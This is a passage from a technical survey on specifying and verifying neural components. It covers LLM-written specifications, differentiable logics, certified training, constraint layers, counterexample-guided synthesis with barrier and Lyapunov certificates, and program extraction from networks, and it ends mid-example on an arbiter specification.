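Larger models have done better on a harder task. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and asked models to specify which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. One of their illustrations asks for the first position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 if the number is absent. They show four ways to get this wrong:

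- The specification rejects a valid list because it contains a repeated number.
- It accepts a list that is not sorted.
- It rejects the correct answer −1.
- It accepts a later position of the number instead of the first.

The first and third errors make a specification too strict, so a correct program may fail verification. The other two make it too weak, so an incorrect program may pass.

A specification counted as correct only if it gave the right verdict on every test, with an average of more than 200 tests per problem. Many of these were "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. (Newer models have since replaced the best of these, so the scores probably understate what is now possible.)

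A model can solve a problem and still specify it wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification.

Other studies count how often a verifier can prove that a program meets its generated specification. *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) reports success rates of 83–95% for three language models that annotated C programs, and concludes that the method is viable. But a buggy program should fail against a correct specification, so a high success rate can mean that the specifications miss bugs.

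Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 1,403 C programs, 903 of them incorrect. They asked models to write specifications from the requirement and the code, without saying whether the code was right. Some incorrect programs passed verification because the specification was too weak to expose the bug. Others passed because the model had copied the bug into the specification. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve the problem. Having the model reason about the program in ordinary language was better at predicting whether the code met its requirement.

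Incomplete specifications can still be useful. *Intent Formalization* (2026) cites an experiment in which conditions written by language models caught one in eight of several hundred real bugs in large Java projects. Daikon, an established tool for inferring program properties, had missed some of the bugs they caught.

### Checking for inherited mistakes

The main objection to all of these methods is that a specification inherits the flaws of its source, which may be a faulty network, a set of runs that omits an important case, or a translator that mistranslated the requirement. Verification does not help, because it only checks the system against the specification.

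Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give an example in *claimcheck*. Someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

Researchers have proposed several checks, the most direct of which is to try the specification on cases with known answers, as Agarwal and colleagues did. For the brake, a good specification must reject a force of only 0.3 at a distance of x = 0.25. The mined rule accepts it because the rule covers only distances up to 0.15. The tests have to include cases that should fail, because with only valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% instead of 58%. Codeforces supplies thousands of cases with agreed answers, but for most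 systems somebody would have to create them.

When a trusted reference formula exists, a program can decide whether a translated formula has the same meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) uses the tool Spot to check whether the two formulas allow exactly the same runs. This is a reliable way to score translators in a benchmark, but it is less useful for a new requirement, because anyone who already had a reference formula would not need the translation. The check also requires both formulas to use the same vocabulary. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses a language model as judge, partly because a correct translation may use a different name for the same thing.

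Language models that judge specifications miss errors. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex assess its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong. Amster and colleagues suspect that a model that has seen the requirement tends to read it into the specification, even when it is missing. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore uses back-translation. One model translates the specification into English without seeing the requirement, and a second compares the translation with the requirement. In one of their examples, the requirement is to remove the first element of a list, but the back-translation describes a list without its last element, so the mismatch is easy to see.

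To measure how well this works, Amster and colleagues needed specifications that they knew to be wrong. They made most of them by mutation, which means introducing small deliberate changes, such as a different constant or a weaker condition. They also rewrote some specifications without changing their meaning, so that a judge could not score well just by spotting edits. (Engineers can use mutation on the program as well. If a deliberately broken program still meets the specification, the specification is too weak.)

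The benchmark has 3,234 items in four formal languages. The score averages how often a judge accepts right specifications and how often it rejects wrong ones. Claimcheck scored between 88% and 93%, depending on the language, while a single model given both texts and the same guidance scored between 83% and 89%. Most of the improvement came from rejecting fewer right specifications. On Lean theorems, claimcheck rejected only 88% of the wrong specifications, compared with 96% for the single model, so claimcheck is the worse choice there when a wrong specification would be dangerous. In a variant that also showed the judge the formal text, the advantage almost disappeared with the strongest judge.

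### Can people tell a right specification from a wrong one?

All these checks ultimately depend on someone who knows what the system should do. Papers on temporal logic often say that people can read its formulas, which would let that person check the specification directly. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers that made such claims, and none had tested them on anyone other than the papers' own authors.

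In one experiment, 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, judged specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification in signal temporal logic for the blue team's plans, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could meet it, or that it allowed blue to lose. They saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Beforehand, they had instructions and practice questions with feedback, and they earned extra money for correct answers.

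On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning plan, without looking for a losing one.

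Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). They were also very confident, and equally confident whether their answers were right or wrong. Participants preferred the English text, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. A person who reads a back-translated specification in plain English may therefore still not see what it allows.

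The game was new to everyone in the experiment, and engineers who know their own system might do better, so Siu and colleagues do not apply the 45% to real validation work. But a real robot's specifications are longer than those in the experiment, which would probably make the real task harder.

Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students and researchers who knew linear temporal logic judged whether a single run satisfied a formula. Accuracy was higher on this easier task, but people again had more trouble when the run did not satisfy the formula. Siu and colleagues also describe earlier work on the specification language Z, in which years of experience predicted accuracy best. Short courses helped people read the notation, but not interpret it correctly.

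Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example runs alongside a specification, or asking them to choose the valid one among several. They also suggest training people to look for cases that break a rule, as auditors do.

A later user study on a different task had more encouraging results. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used temporal-logic queries to ask an interactive system about a simulated car's behaviour. Most could write relevant queries and understand the results, and they improved with practice. Some confused "behind" with "in front of", and some ignored constraints they did not understand.

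## Can a specification be trained into a model?

Once someone has written and checked a property, the easiest way to use it is to include it in training. Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly shifting each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the examples. If a program can turn the property into a second loss, gradient descent can reduce both at once.

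*Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) defines a differentiable logic as a specification language together with a translation of its formulas into loss functions. Several such logics exist, and they translate the same formula differently.

### From a formula to a loss

DL2, which Fischer and colleagues published in 2019, was one of the first designed for neural networks. Its loss is zero when a formula is true and positive when it is false. Comparisons follow a simple rule:

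t ≤ u becomes max(0, t − u)

The braking network's output y should be at least 0.5 at short distances, so the requirement "0.5 ≤ y" becomes the loss max(0, 0.5 − y). An output of 0.2 has a loss of 0.3, and an output of 0.5 or more has a loss of 0.

Fuzzy logics are older and give each formula a truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Training adjusts the model to raise this value. In the table, a and b are the truth values of two smaller formulas.

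| Formula | DL2 | Gödel fuzzy logic | Product fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a + b | min(a, b) | ab |
| a or b | ab | max(a, b) | a + b − ab |
| if a then b | rewritten as "not a, or b" | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a |

DL2 has no separate rule for "not". Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) explain in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* that DL2 instead moves each "not" inwards until it applies to a comparison, then replaces that comparison with its opposite.

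The choice of rule for "and" affects learning. Gödel's "and" depends only on the less true of the two parts, so training gets no signal about the other. DL2's sum depends on both parts, but it counts a repeated requirement twice. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no rule for "and" can avoid both problems and also give the same result however three or more requirements are grouped.

### Searching for the worst input

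The braking property covers every distance up to 0.3, so a loss at one distance isn't enough. Property-driven training therefore looks for the worst input and minimises

prediction loss + λ × (largest property loss over the inputs covered)

where λ sets how much the property counts. The usual search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random input, moves it in the direction that raises the property loss, and brings it back to the edge of the region whenever it leaves.

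*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) turns the condition on the inputs into a box to search and translates only the condition on the outputs into a loss. The braking example shows why this helps. DL2 would translate the whole rule, "if x ≤ 0.3 then y ≥ 0.5", into the product (0.3 − x) × max(0, 0.5 − y) for distances below 0.3. That product is largest at x = 0.225, although the network's worst violation is at x = 0.3.

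With the box, the search should end at x = 0.3. There the hidden value h is 0.2, the output y = wh + b is also 0.2, and the loss is 0.3. Suppose that training adjusts only w and b. A small increase in w lowers the loss by 0.2 times that increase, and a small increase in b lowers it by the full amount. A gradient step of size 0.1 therefore adds 0.02 to w and 0.1 to b:

w = 1.02, b = 0.1

y = 1.02 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.304

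loss = 0.5 − 0.304 = 0.196

The violation is smaller, and the network now brakes hard enough up to about x = 0.2 instead of 0.15, but the property is still false. Two more steps raise the output at 0.3 to 0.512 and bring the loss there to zero. Even zero loss at 0.3 does not prove the property without a separate argument that 0.3 is the worst distance. The steps also raise b to 0.3, so the car now brakes with a force of 0.3 when the road is clear. Training on recorded driving as well would lower b, and the result would depend on λ.

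The search can also miss the violation altogether. At x = 0.1 the original network outputs 0.6, so the DL2 loss is zero. It stays zero for small moves in either direction, so a search that starts there has no slope to follow. The signed scores of signal temporal logic (STL) avoid this. Written as a loss, the score is 0.5 − y, which is −0.1 at x = 0.1 and rises steadily towards x = 0.3.

### What the comparisons found

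Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan compared several logics in 2023 and found that the weight given to the property loss was hard to tune and strongly affected the results. The 2025 framework adjusts this weight automatically. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues tested it on MNIST's handwritten digits, with the property that changing each pixel by up to 0.3 must not change any output by more than 0.05. A network trained without the property classified 99.3% of test images correctly, but the property held under PGD attack on only 0.5% of them. With DL2, the property held under attack on 92.4% of images, and accuracy fell to 97.0%. Fuzzy logic gave about the same protection, but accuracy fell to 86.3%.

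They also trained a controller for a gliding drone modelled on the seeds of the Javan cucumber. One property required the drone to pitch down when it was far above its intended path. Training with DL2 raised the share of test inputs on which this property withstood attack from 34% to 98%, but nearly doubled the controller's typical error. Another property limited how sharply the output could change. Training with fuzzy logic raised the share for this property from 0% to 94%, but the error grew sixfold, to 18% of the output's range.

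A later comparison showed that an attack that finds no violation is weak evidence that a network meets its specification. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, 2026) trained networks with seven logics, attacked them, and then ran the verifier Marabou on a sample of test images. For the MNIST networks in the table, the property was that the correct digit keeps the highest score when each pixel changes by up to 0.2. QLL is their own logic, and the figures are averages over five training runs.

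| Training | Accuracy | Withstood attack | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logic | 97.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Product | 97.6% | 94.3% | 0% | 0.5% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

The Gödel network looked best under attack, but the verifier found counterexamples for more than 99% of the images it checked. Flinkow and colleagues note that an attack's strength depends on the loss it uses. Fuzzy losses go flat once a formula holds, which probably left both the attack and the training without a gradient to follow.

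QLL did best on most of the properties tested, but its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points on its 46%. In one task, a network had to recognise the visible faces of a die without reporting two opposite faces at once. Training with QLL allowed this property to be proved in only 14.7% of cases. With DL2, 90% of cases withstood attack but only 3.2% were proved, fewer than the 6.2% for a network trained without logic. QLL's inventors ran this comparison themselves, on small networks, and call the experiments "purely demonstrative".

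A network can also satisfy a formula without learning what the formula's author intended. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a test in which the network gets no labelled images of a 6 and has to learn the digit from the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when rotated. The network can obey this rule by never classifying a rotated image as a 9, so the paper separately measures how often the network recognises a 6.

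### Why the trained objective and the verified property differ

Part of the difference comes from PGD, which returns the worst input it finds, so the training loss can be lower than the true worst case. Training also averages the loss over examples and balances the property against accuracy, whereas a single violation makes the property false.

Training and verification may not use the same property. Cordeiro and colleagues report such mismatches for simple robustness. For example, an engineer might train a network to keep the right label under small input changes, then use a verifier to check whether its scores change by at most δ. The scores can change by much more than δ without changing the label. Generating both the loss and the verifier's query from a single specification, as the Vehicle language does, removes this mismatch.

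Even with the same formula, a smooth loss can disagree with the logic. QLL treats negative values as true and translates "a or b" as

−(1/p) × log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

which approaches the smaller of a and b as p grows. Suppose that both parts are false, with a = b = 0.1. At p = 5, a setting used in the experiments, the result is about −0.04, which counts as true. Flinkow and colleagues proved that QLL's verdicts match ordinary logic when p is infinite, but they have no bound on the error for the finite values used in training.

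Verifiers usually read a copy of the network converted to the ONNX exchange format. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this conversion as largely manual and unverified, so a proof about the copy may not hold for the original.

### Training on an upper bound

Certified training replaces the search with a calculation that can overestimate the worst-case loss but never underestimate it. The most successful version uses interval bound propagation, the same range calculation that a verifier can use. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, set out the calculation for one layer. If the inputs have centre c and extend by r on each side, a layer with weights W and biases d produces

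new centre = Wc + d

new half-width = |W|r

where |W| means the weights without their minus signs. The ReLU then applies to the two ends of the range.

In the braking network, the distances from 0 to 0.3 have centre 0.15 and half-width 0.15. The first layer multiplies by −2 and adds 0.8, so the new centre is 0.5 and the new half-width is 0.3, which again gives the range from 0.2 to 0.8. With the original w and b, the certified loss is therefore 0.3. With the weights after three gradient steps, w = 1.06 and b = 0.3, y lies between 0.512 and 1.148. The certified loss is then zero, which this time proves that the network meets the specification for every distance in the range.

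The ranges become too wide in larger networks partly because interval arithmetic ignores how values depend on each other. If two neurons both output ReLU(x) and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but for x between 0 and 1 the calculated range is −1 to 1. Certified training pushes the network towards weights that keep such ranges narrow, which leaves less freedom to fit the training examples.

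Training networks to be provably robust still greatly reduces their accuracy on photographs. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture. They trained the first, the "teacher", against attacks only, and the second using the teacher's outputs and interval bounds. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small colour photographs. The last column counts images that the second network classified correctly and a verifier proved robust.

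| Images and allowed change per pixel | Teacher's accuracy | Second network's accuracy | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

The verifier failed to prove any of the teachers robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image. A network can still resist attacks when the verifier can't prove that it is robust. The CIFAR-10 teacher trained for changes of 2/255 classified 72% of images correctly under attack, more than the second network's 68%, but nearly all of the second network's 68% came with a proof.

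Kaulen and colleagues tuned older methods more thoroughly and got a slightly better balance in some cases, such as 82.0% accuracy with 64.1% proved on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They also found that much of the reported progress came from poor tuning of the methods used for comparison, as *CTBENCH* (2024) had already found. At 8/255, plain interval training did about as well as its successors. Researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same for their main results to keep them comparable. Tuning on separate images almost always gave worse results on CIFAR-10, so the published figures are somewhat too high.

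The best current methods mix the interval loss with the loss from an attack, or pass only a small part of the allowed region through the network. The resulting loss is no longer a true upper bound, so the guarantee comes from a verifier that checks each image afterwards. Melis and colleagues report that training with tighter bounds consistently gives worse results, perhaps because the loss becomes harder to minimise.

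Nearly all of this work concerns robustness. Interval bounds also work for simple rules about ranges, such as the braking property, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that certified training usually supports far fewer kinds of property than differentiable logics do.

### Building the limit into the network

An architecture can also provide a guarantee whatever weights training finds. In a Lipschitz-bounded network, the scores can change by at most L times the change in the input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this gives a robustness proof from a single run of the network. With ordinary straight-line distance, the label cannot change within a radius of

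(highest score − second-highest score) / (L × √2)

If L is 1 and the two scores are 3.0 and 1.6, the radius is about 0.99. Designers keep L at 1 by building every layer so that it never increases the distance between two inputs. One such network, SortNet, is both correct and provably robust on 40.4% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, the best figure in the comparison by Melis and colleagues.

Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, by up to 8 percentage points. Its networks had to omit attention, the central operation of transformers, because attention's Lipschitz constant is hard to control. As with other robustness proofs, the certificate doesn't show that a prediction is correct.

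Other architectures enforce rules about the output itself. Their last layer projects what the rest of the network produces, which usually means replacing it with the nearest allowed output. In the brake example, the layer would raise any output that is too weak up to 0.5. A filter outside the model could do the same, but this layer is present during training, so the other weights can adapt to it.

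The allowed set determines which method works:

- *CAffNet* (2026) handles any number of linear inequalities on the outputs, which may change with the input. It computes the result directly, without a repeated search.
- *Pinet* (2025) handles many convex sets, which are sets that contain the straight line between any two of their points. These sets can have curved boundaries.
- Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, handle nonlinear equations and inequalities by repeatedly approximating them with linear ones. The output can come as close to satisfying them as the user wants, but only under certain mathematical conditions.

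The aircraft system ACAS Xu chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Its Property 5 requires "strong right" to have the lowest score. This amounts to four linear inequalities that must all hold, so the allowed set is convex and suits *CAffNet*. Property 3 only requires some other advisory to score lower than "clear of conflict". At least one of four inequalities must hold, and the allowed set is not convex. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues mention newer layers for non-convex sets like this one, such as the Disjunctive Refinement Layer.

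All these layers need a formula for the allowed outputs at each input, so they can't enforce "detect every pedestrian". A layer that processes one input at a time also doesn't directly enforce robustness or monotonicity, because these properties relate the outputs at different inputs.

Projection can also interfere with learning. Suppose a recorded driver braked with a force of 0.8 at x = 0.25, where the braking network outputs 0.3. The layer raises this to 0.5, which is still too weak. Increasing the network's output slightly, from 0.3 to 0.31, would leave the final output at 0.5, so this example gives gradient descent no signal to make the network brake harder. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) proposes a different kind of projection partly for this reason. It also notes that researchers still know little about how far such layers leave a network from the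 best solution the constraints allow.

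## Can a component be synthesised so that it is correct from the start?

Training starts from examples, and a property enters only as an extra loss or a special layer. Synthesis starts from the specification and searches for a component that meets it. Alonzo Church posed the problem for circuits in 1957, and it has the same form for a program, a controller or a network:

find a program p such that, for every input x, S(x, p(x)) holds

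A synthesised program must meet its specification on every input, and there are usually infinitely many. Finding a program that works on a few inputs is often easy, so most methods split the work between a learner and a verifier. The learner generates a candidate that is correct on a short list of inputs, and the verifier checks it on every possible input. If the candidate fails, the verifier adds a counterexample to the list, and the learner generates a new candidate. Researchers call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS).

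### Synthesising the brake

The brake must output a force y of at least 0.5 whenever the scaled distance x is at most 0.3. Suppose the learner is limited to programs with at most one "if" and always proposes the simplest program that fits its list.

1. The list is empty, so the learner proposes y = 0. The verifier returns x = 0.1.
2. The learner proposes y = 0.5 at every distance. The verifier accepts.

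This program meets the specification, but the car never stops braking. A network trained on recorded driving would have learned that a clear road needs no braking, but a synthesiser has only the specification. The engineer therefore adds a requirement that y be 0 whenever x is at least 0.6, and the loop continues.

3. The verifier now rejects y = 0.5 and returns x = 0.8.
4. The learner proposes "if x ≤ 0.1 then 0.5, else 0". The verifier returns x = 0.3.
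5. The learner proposes "if x ≤ 0.3 then 0.5, else 0". The verifier accepts.

The guarantee comes entirely from the verifier, so the learner can be a solver, a neural network or a language model that is often wrong. But the loop may never end. If the verifier had returned 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.275, halving the distance to 0.3 each time, this learner would have kept raising its threshold without reaching it.

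### Certificates

A controller acts again and again, so a proof has to cover an unlimited number of steps. Control engineers do this with a certificate, a function of the system's state whose conditions a verifier can check one step at a time. Suppose that a system halves its state x at each step, starts with |x| at most 1, and is unsafe if |x| is ever 2 or more. A function B is a barrier certificate for this system if it meets three conditions:

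1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. Whenever B(x) ≤ 0, the next state also satisfies B(x/2) ≤ 0.

The system starts where B is zero or negative, and no step can take it to where B is positive. B is positive in every unsafe state, so the system never reaches one.

Suppose that the learner proposes B(x) = x − 1. Every starting state has x ≤ 1, so the first condition holds. The third holds too, because if x ≤ 1 then x/2 ≤ 1. But the unsafe state x = −2 gives B = −3, so the second condition fails and the verifier returns −2. A candidate that treats both directions alike is B(x) = x² − 1:

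- If |x| ≤ 1, then x² ≤ 1, so B(x) ≤ 0.
- If |x| ≥ 2, then x² ≥ 4, so B(x) ≥ 3.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then x² ≤ 1, so B(x/2) = x²/4 − 1 ≤ −0.75.

All three conditions hold, and the system is safe forever. The counterexample refuted only the candidate, since the system itself was safe all along.

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target state. It must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. For a system that halves x at every step, V(x) = x² works because each step changes it by x²/4 − x² = −0.75x². In more complicated systems, these conditions usually hold only near the target, so researchers look for a large region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the system is certain to settle at the target.

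The learner can search for the controller and the certificates at the same time. Suppose the state doubles at each step unless a controller adds a correction u = −kx, so that the next state is (2 − k)x. With k = 0.5, the state x = 1 moves to 1.5, which violates the third barrier condition. With k = 1.5, the controlled system is the halving system, and both certificates work. With k = 1, x stays constant, which is safe but violates the Lyapunov conditions because x does not move towards zero.

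### Training a controller with its certificate

In neural versions, the controller, the certificate or both are networks. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) trains both networks for two systems with two-dimensional states, a pendulum balanced upright and a vehicle following a circular path. Training the pair from scratch often fails, so the controller is first trained to imitate a standard linear one. The certificate is then trained for this controller, and finally the two are trained together on states where the certificate does not decrease. A solver checks the result over the whole region. If the check fails, the solver returns counterexamples for another round of training.

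Ledesma Martin and Pauli tried six forms of certificate, with five runs each on both systems, and 59 of the 60 runs succeeded within 15 minutes. The average time was between one and six minutes, depending on the system and the form. On the pendulum, the best neural certificate proved a region more than twice as large as a plain quadratic function did. On the path-following task, its region was only slightly larger. When they then extended the proofs outwards without retraining, the quadratic function covered a region more than twice as large as any neural certificate did, so a neural certificate is not always worth the extra effort.

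In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for higher-dimensional, continuous-time systems. Training succeeded in all five runs on every system, but they could establish less about the results as the dimension grew.

| System | State dimensions | What they established | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small systems, including a pendulum | 2 | Proof that the system reaches a small region around the target | 3–4 seconds |
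| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | The same | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor drone moving in a plane | 6 | Proof only that it stays within a set of states | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor drone in three dimensions | 12 | No proof; over a million sampled runs all reached the target | – |

For the 12-dimensional drone, a longer search still often found states that violated the certificate's conditions. The cart had a similar problem when Li and colleagues left out the final stage of training, which removes counterexamples. Every controller still passed the test on sampled runs, but none of the certificates could be proved. The controllers may still have been safe, since a faulty certificate doesn't make a controller unsafe, but the only evidence of their safety came from simulations.

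The two-dimensional results are still a large improvement, because the solver dReal, which much of the earlier work used, needed between two minutes and eleven hours for the same proofs. Li and colleagues also found that two earlier methods, including the influential *Neural Lyapunov Control* from 2019, did not ensure that the controlled system would stay at the target after reaching it, so their guarantees of convergence were unsound.

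Difficulty depends on more than dimension. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) trained barrier certificates for given systems, without designing a controller. They replaced the loop with a loss that bounds the worst case over whole sets of states, much as certified training does for images, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. They succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 benchmarks with two to nine dimensions. The nine-dimensional benchmark took 1.1 seconds on average, while the slowest took 19 seconds and had only two dimensions but an exponential in its equations. However, they chose a suitable network for each benchmark, and a single-layer network never succeeded on the slowest one.

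When random disturbances act on a system, the certificate bounds a probability instead. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports neural controllers and certificates for four such systems, each proved to reach its goal and avoid unsafe states with probability at least 0.95. One controller had to swing a pendulum up from hanging almost straight down. *Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization* (2026) uses polynomials instead of networks and solves a sequence of smaller problems. For an eight-dimensional quadrotor, this gave a controller with a proved probability of 0.978 over 20 steps, while solving the whole problem at once ran out of memory.

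Restricting the kind of system is another way to reach high dimensions. In a monotone system, a higher starting state always leads to higher later states. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) shows that a certificate for such a system needs only a finite number of checks near its boundary. This can avoid the usual exponential growth in data, but many systems are not monotone.

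### Language models that propose certificates

A language model can propose certificates because the verifier supplies the guarantee. In *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, Ren and Zhao (2026) fine-tuned a small model to take a system's equations and write a barrier certificate as a formula. Few collections of solved problems exist, so they generated 100,000 problems by starting from the certificate. For each one, they picked a random polynomial B and constructed a system whose motion always decreases B, with some added motion along B's contours. They then placed the starting states near a low point of B and the unsafe states near a high point.

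On 1,000 new problems, the model's success rate fell from 82% in two dimensions to 50% in five. The neural tool FOSSIL, which uses the counterexample loop, fell from 95% to 24%. In five dimensions, the model took an average of 4 seconds and FOSSIL took 35. The test problems came from the same generator as the training data, which favours the model. FOSSIL did much better in the tests by Kranzlmüller and colleagues, solving a nine-dimensional benchmark in every run, so its 24% success rate here is due as much to the generated problems as to the number of dimensions.

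In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have fitted their benchmarks to what solvers can handle. After removing duplicates, near-duplicates and cases outside their scope, they were left with only 7 of 29 published systems with five or more dimensions. They also object to common shortcuts, such as replacing a cosine with a polynomial or leaving out a small region around the target (as both Li and colleagues and Ledesma Martin and Pauli do). Their own benchmark has 105 problems, 25 of them with at least five dimensions, and requires exact proofs.

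In one system, a language model proposes a certificate and, where needed, a controller. The system tests the proposal on sampled states, then passes each condition either to automatic solvers or to an agent that writes proofs in Lean. It returns counterexamples and failed proofs to the language model. In one example, the solvers proved three of four conditions. The fourth contained a cosine and covered an unbounded plane, and the only suitable solver timed out after 30 seconds. The Lean agent proved it on its third attempt.

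Cao and colleagues verified certificates for 81 of the 105 problems, 17 percentage points more than with a single proposal and no feedback. The automatic solvers alone would not have been enough for 22 of the 81.

### From networks to short programs

A certificate leaves the controller as a network that nobody can read. An alternative is to train a network first and then look for a simpler program that behaves like it. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, produces a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. It works in rounds:

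1. Let the current tree control the system, and record the states it reaches.
2. Ask the network what it would have done in each of them.
3. Train a new tree on these answers, giving more weight to states where a wrong action is costly.

The first step matters because a tree that makes a small mistake soon reaches states the network would never have visited, and the tree has to learn to recover from them. Bastani and colleagues proved that one of their trees never loses a toy version of Pong, and that another keeps a pole balanced on a cart.

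*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, by Verma and colleagues in the same year, searched for short programs in a purpose-built language, using a trained network as a guide. Its programs for a simulated racing car drove more smoothly than the network and transferred better to new tracks. But the best network may behave in ways no short program can imitate, so a 2019 successor, PROPEL, alternates between improving a policy with gradients and replacing it with the closest program it can find. This way, the program also shapes the next round of training.

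The same idea applies to networks that process sequences. In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extracted finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states, from recurrent networks. They used a counterexample loop that ran the network on sequences to see which ones it accepted. Comparing a network with an automaton can also expose the network's mistakes. In one case, it soon turned up short strings that a network with perfect test accuracy misclassified.

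*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that converts recurrent neural networks into Python code. MIPS first looks for the smallest recurrent network that performs a task perfectly on test data. It then simplifies the weights and groups the network's internal states into clusters. If the clusters correspond to bits or whole numbers, MIPS records the network's behaviour in a lookup table and searches for a short formula that reproduces the table.

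For the addition of two binary numbers, the internal states formed four clusters, which correspond to two bits: the current digit of the answer and the carry. If b is the carry and c and d are the next digits to add, the extracted program computes

digit = b xor c xor d

new carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

where "xor" gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 1 and 1, the program starts with no carry, outputs 0 and carries 1. At the next position it adds only the carry and outputs 1, so the answer is binary 10, or two. This is the method children learn at school, and nobody had given it to the network.

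MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, such as adding up the last few numbers in a list. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples, but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Current language models would probably do much better. Michaud and colleagues left out any task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the MIPS result measures only how often extraction works after training has succeeded. MIPS failed when the network's internal states were too noisy to form clean clusters, or when the network stored information in continuous quantities, as it did when finding the most frequent number in a list.

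"Solved" here means the program was right on all the test data. Michaud and colleagues proved only the adder correct for binary numbers of any length, which they did by hand using the verification language Dafny. An extracted program is easier to verify than a network, but someone still has to supply the specification and the proof.

Synthesis does not automatically produce readable code either. The program for adding the last five numbers just stored and added them when the simplification step was used, but was full of constants such as 190 and 483 without it.

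### Specifications that no system can meet

Synthesis can also fail because no component can satisfy the specification. Suppose the brake must output at least 0.5 at short distances and at most 0.2 on ice. At a short distance on ice, no output satisfies both rules, so the specification is unrealisable. A complete synthesis method reports this conflict, whereas training would hide it by producing a compromise, such as 0.35, that breaks both rules.

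Conflicts are harder to see when the system has to respond to its environment over time. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, use the example of an arbiter, a component that decides which of two devices may use a shared connection on a chip. It has to meet four guarantees:

- If device 1 asks for access, it eventually gets it.
- The same holds for device 2.
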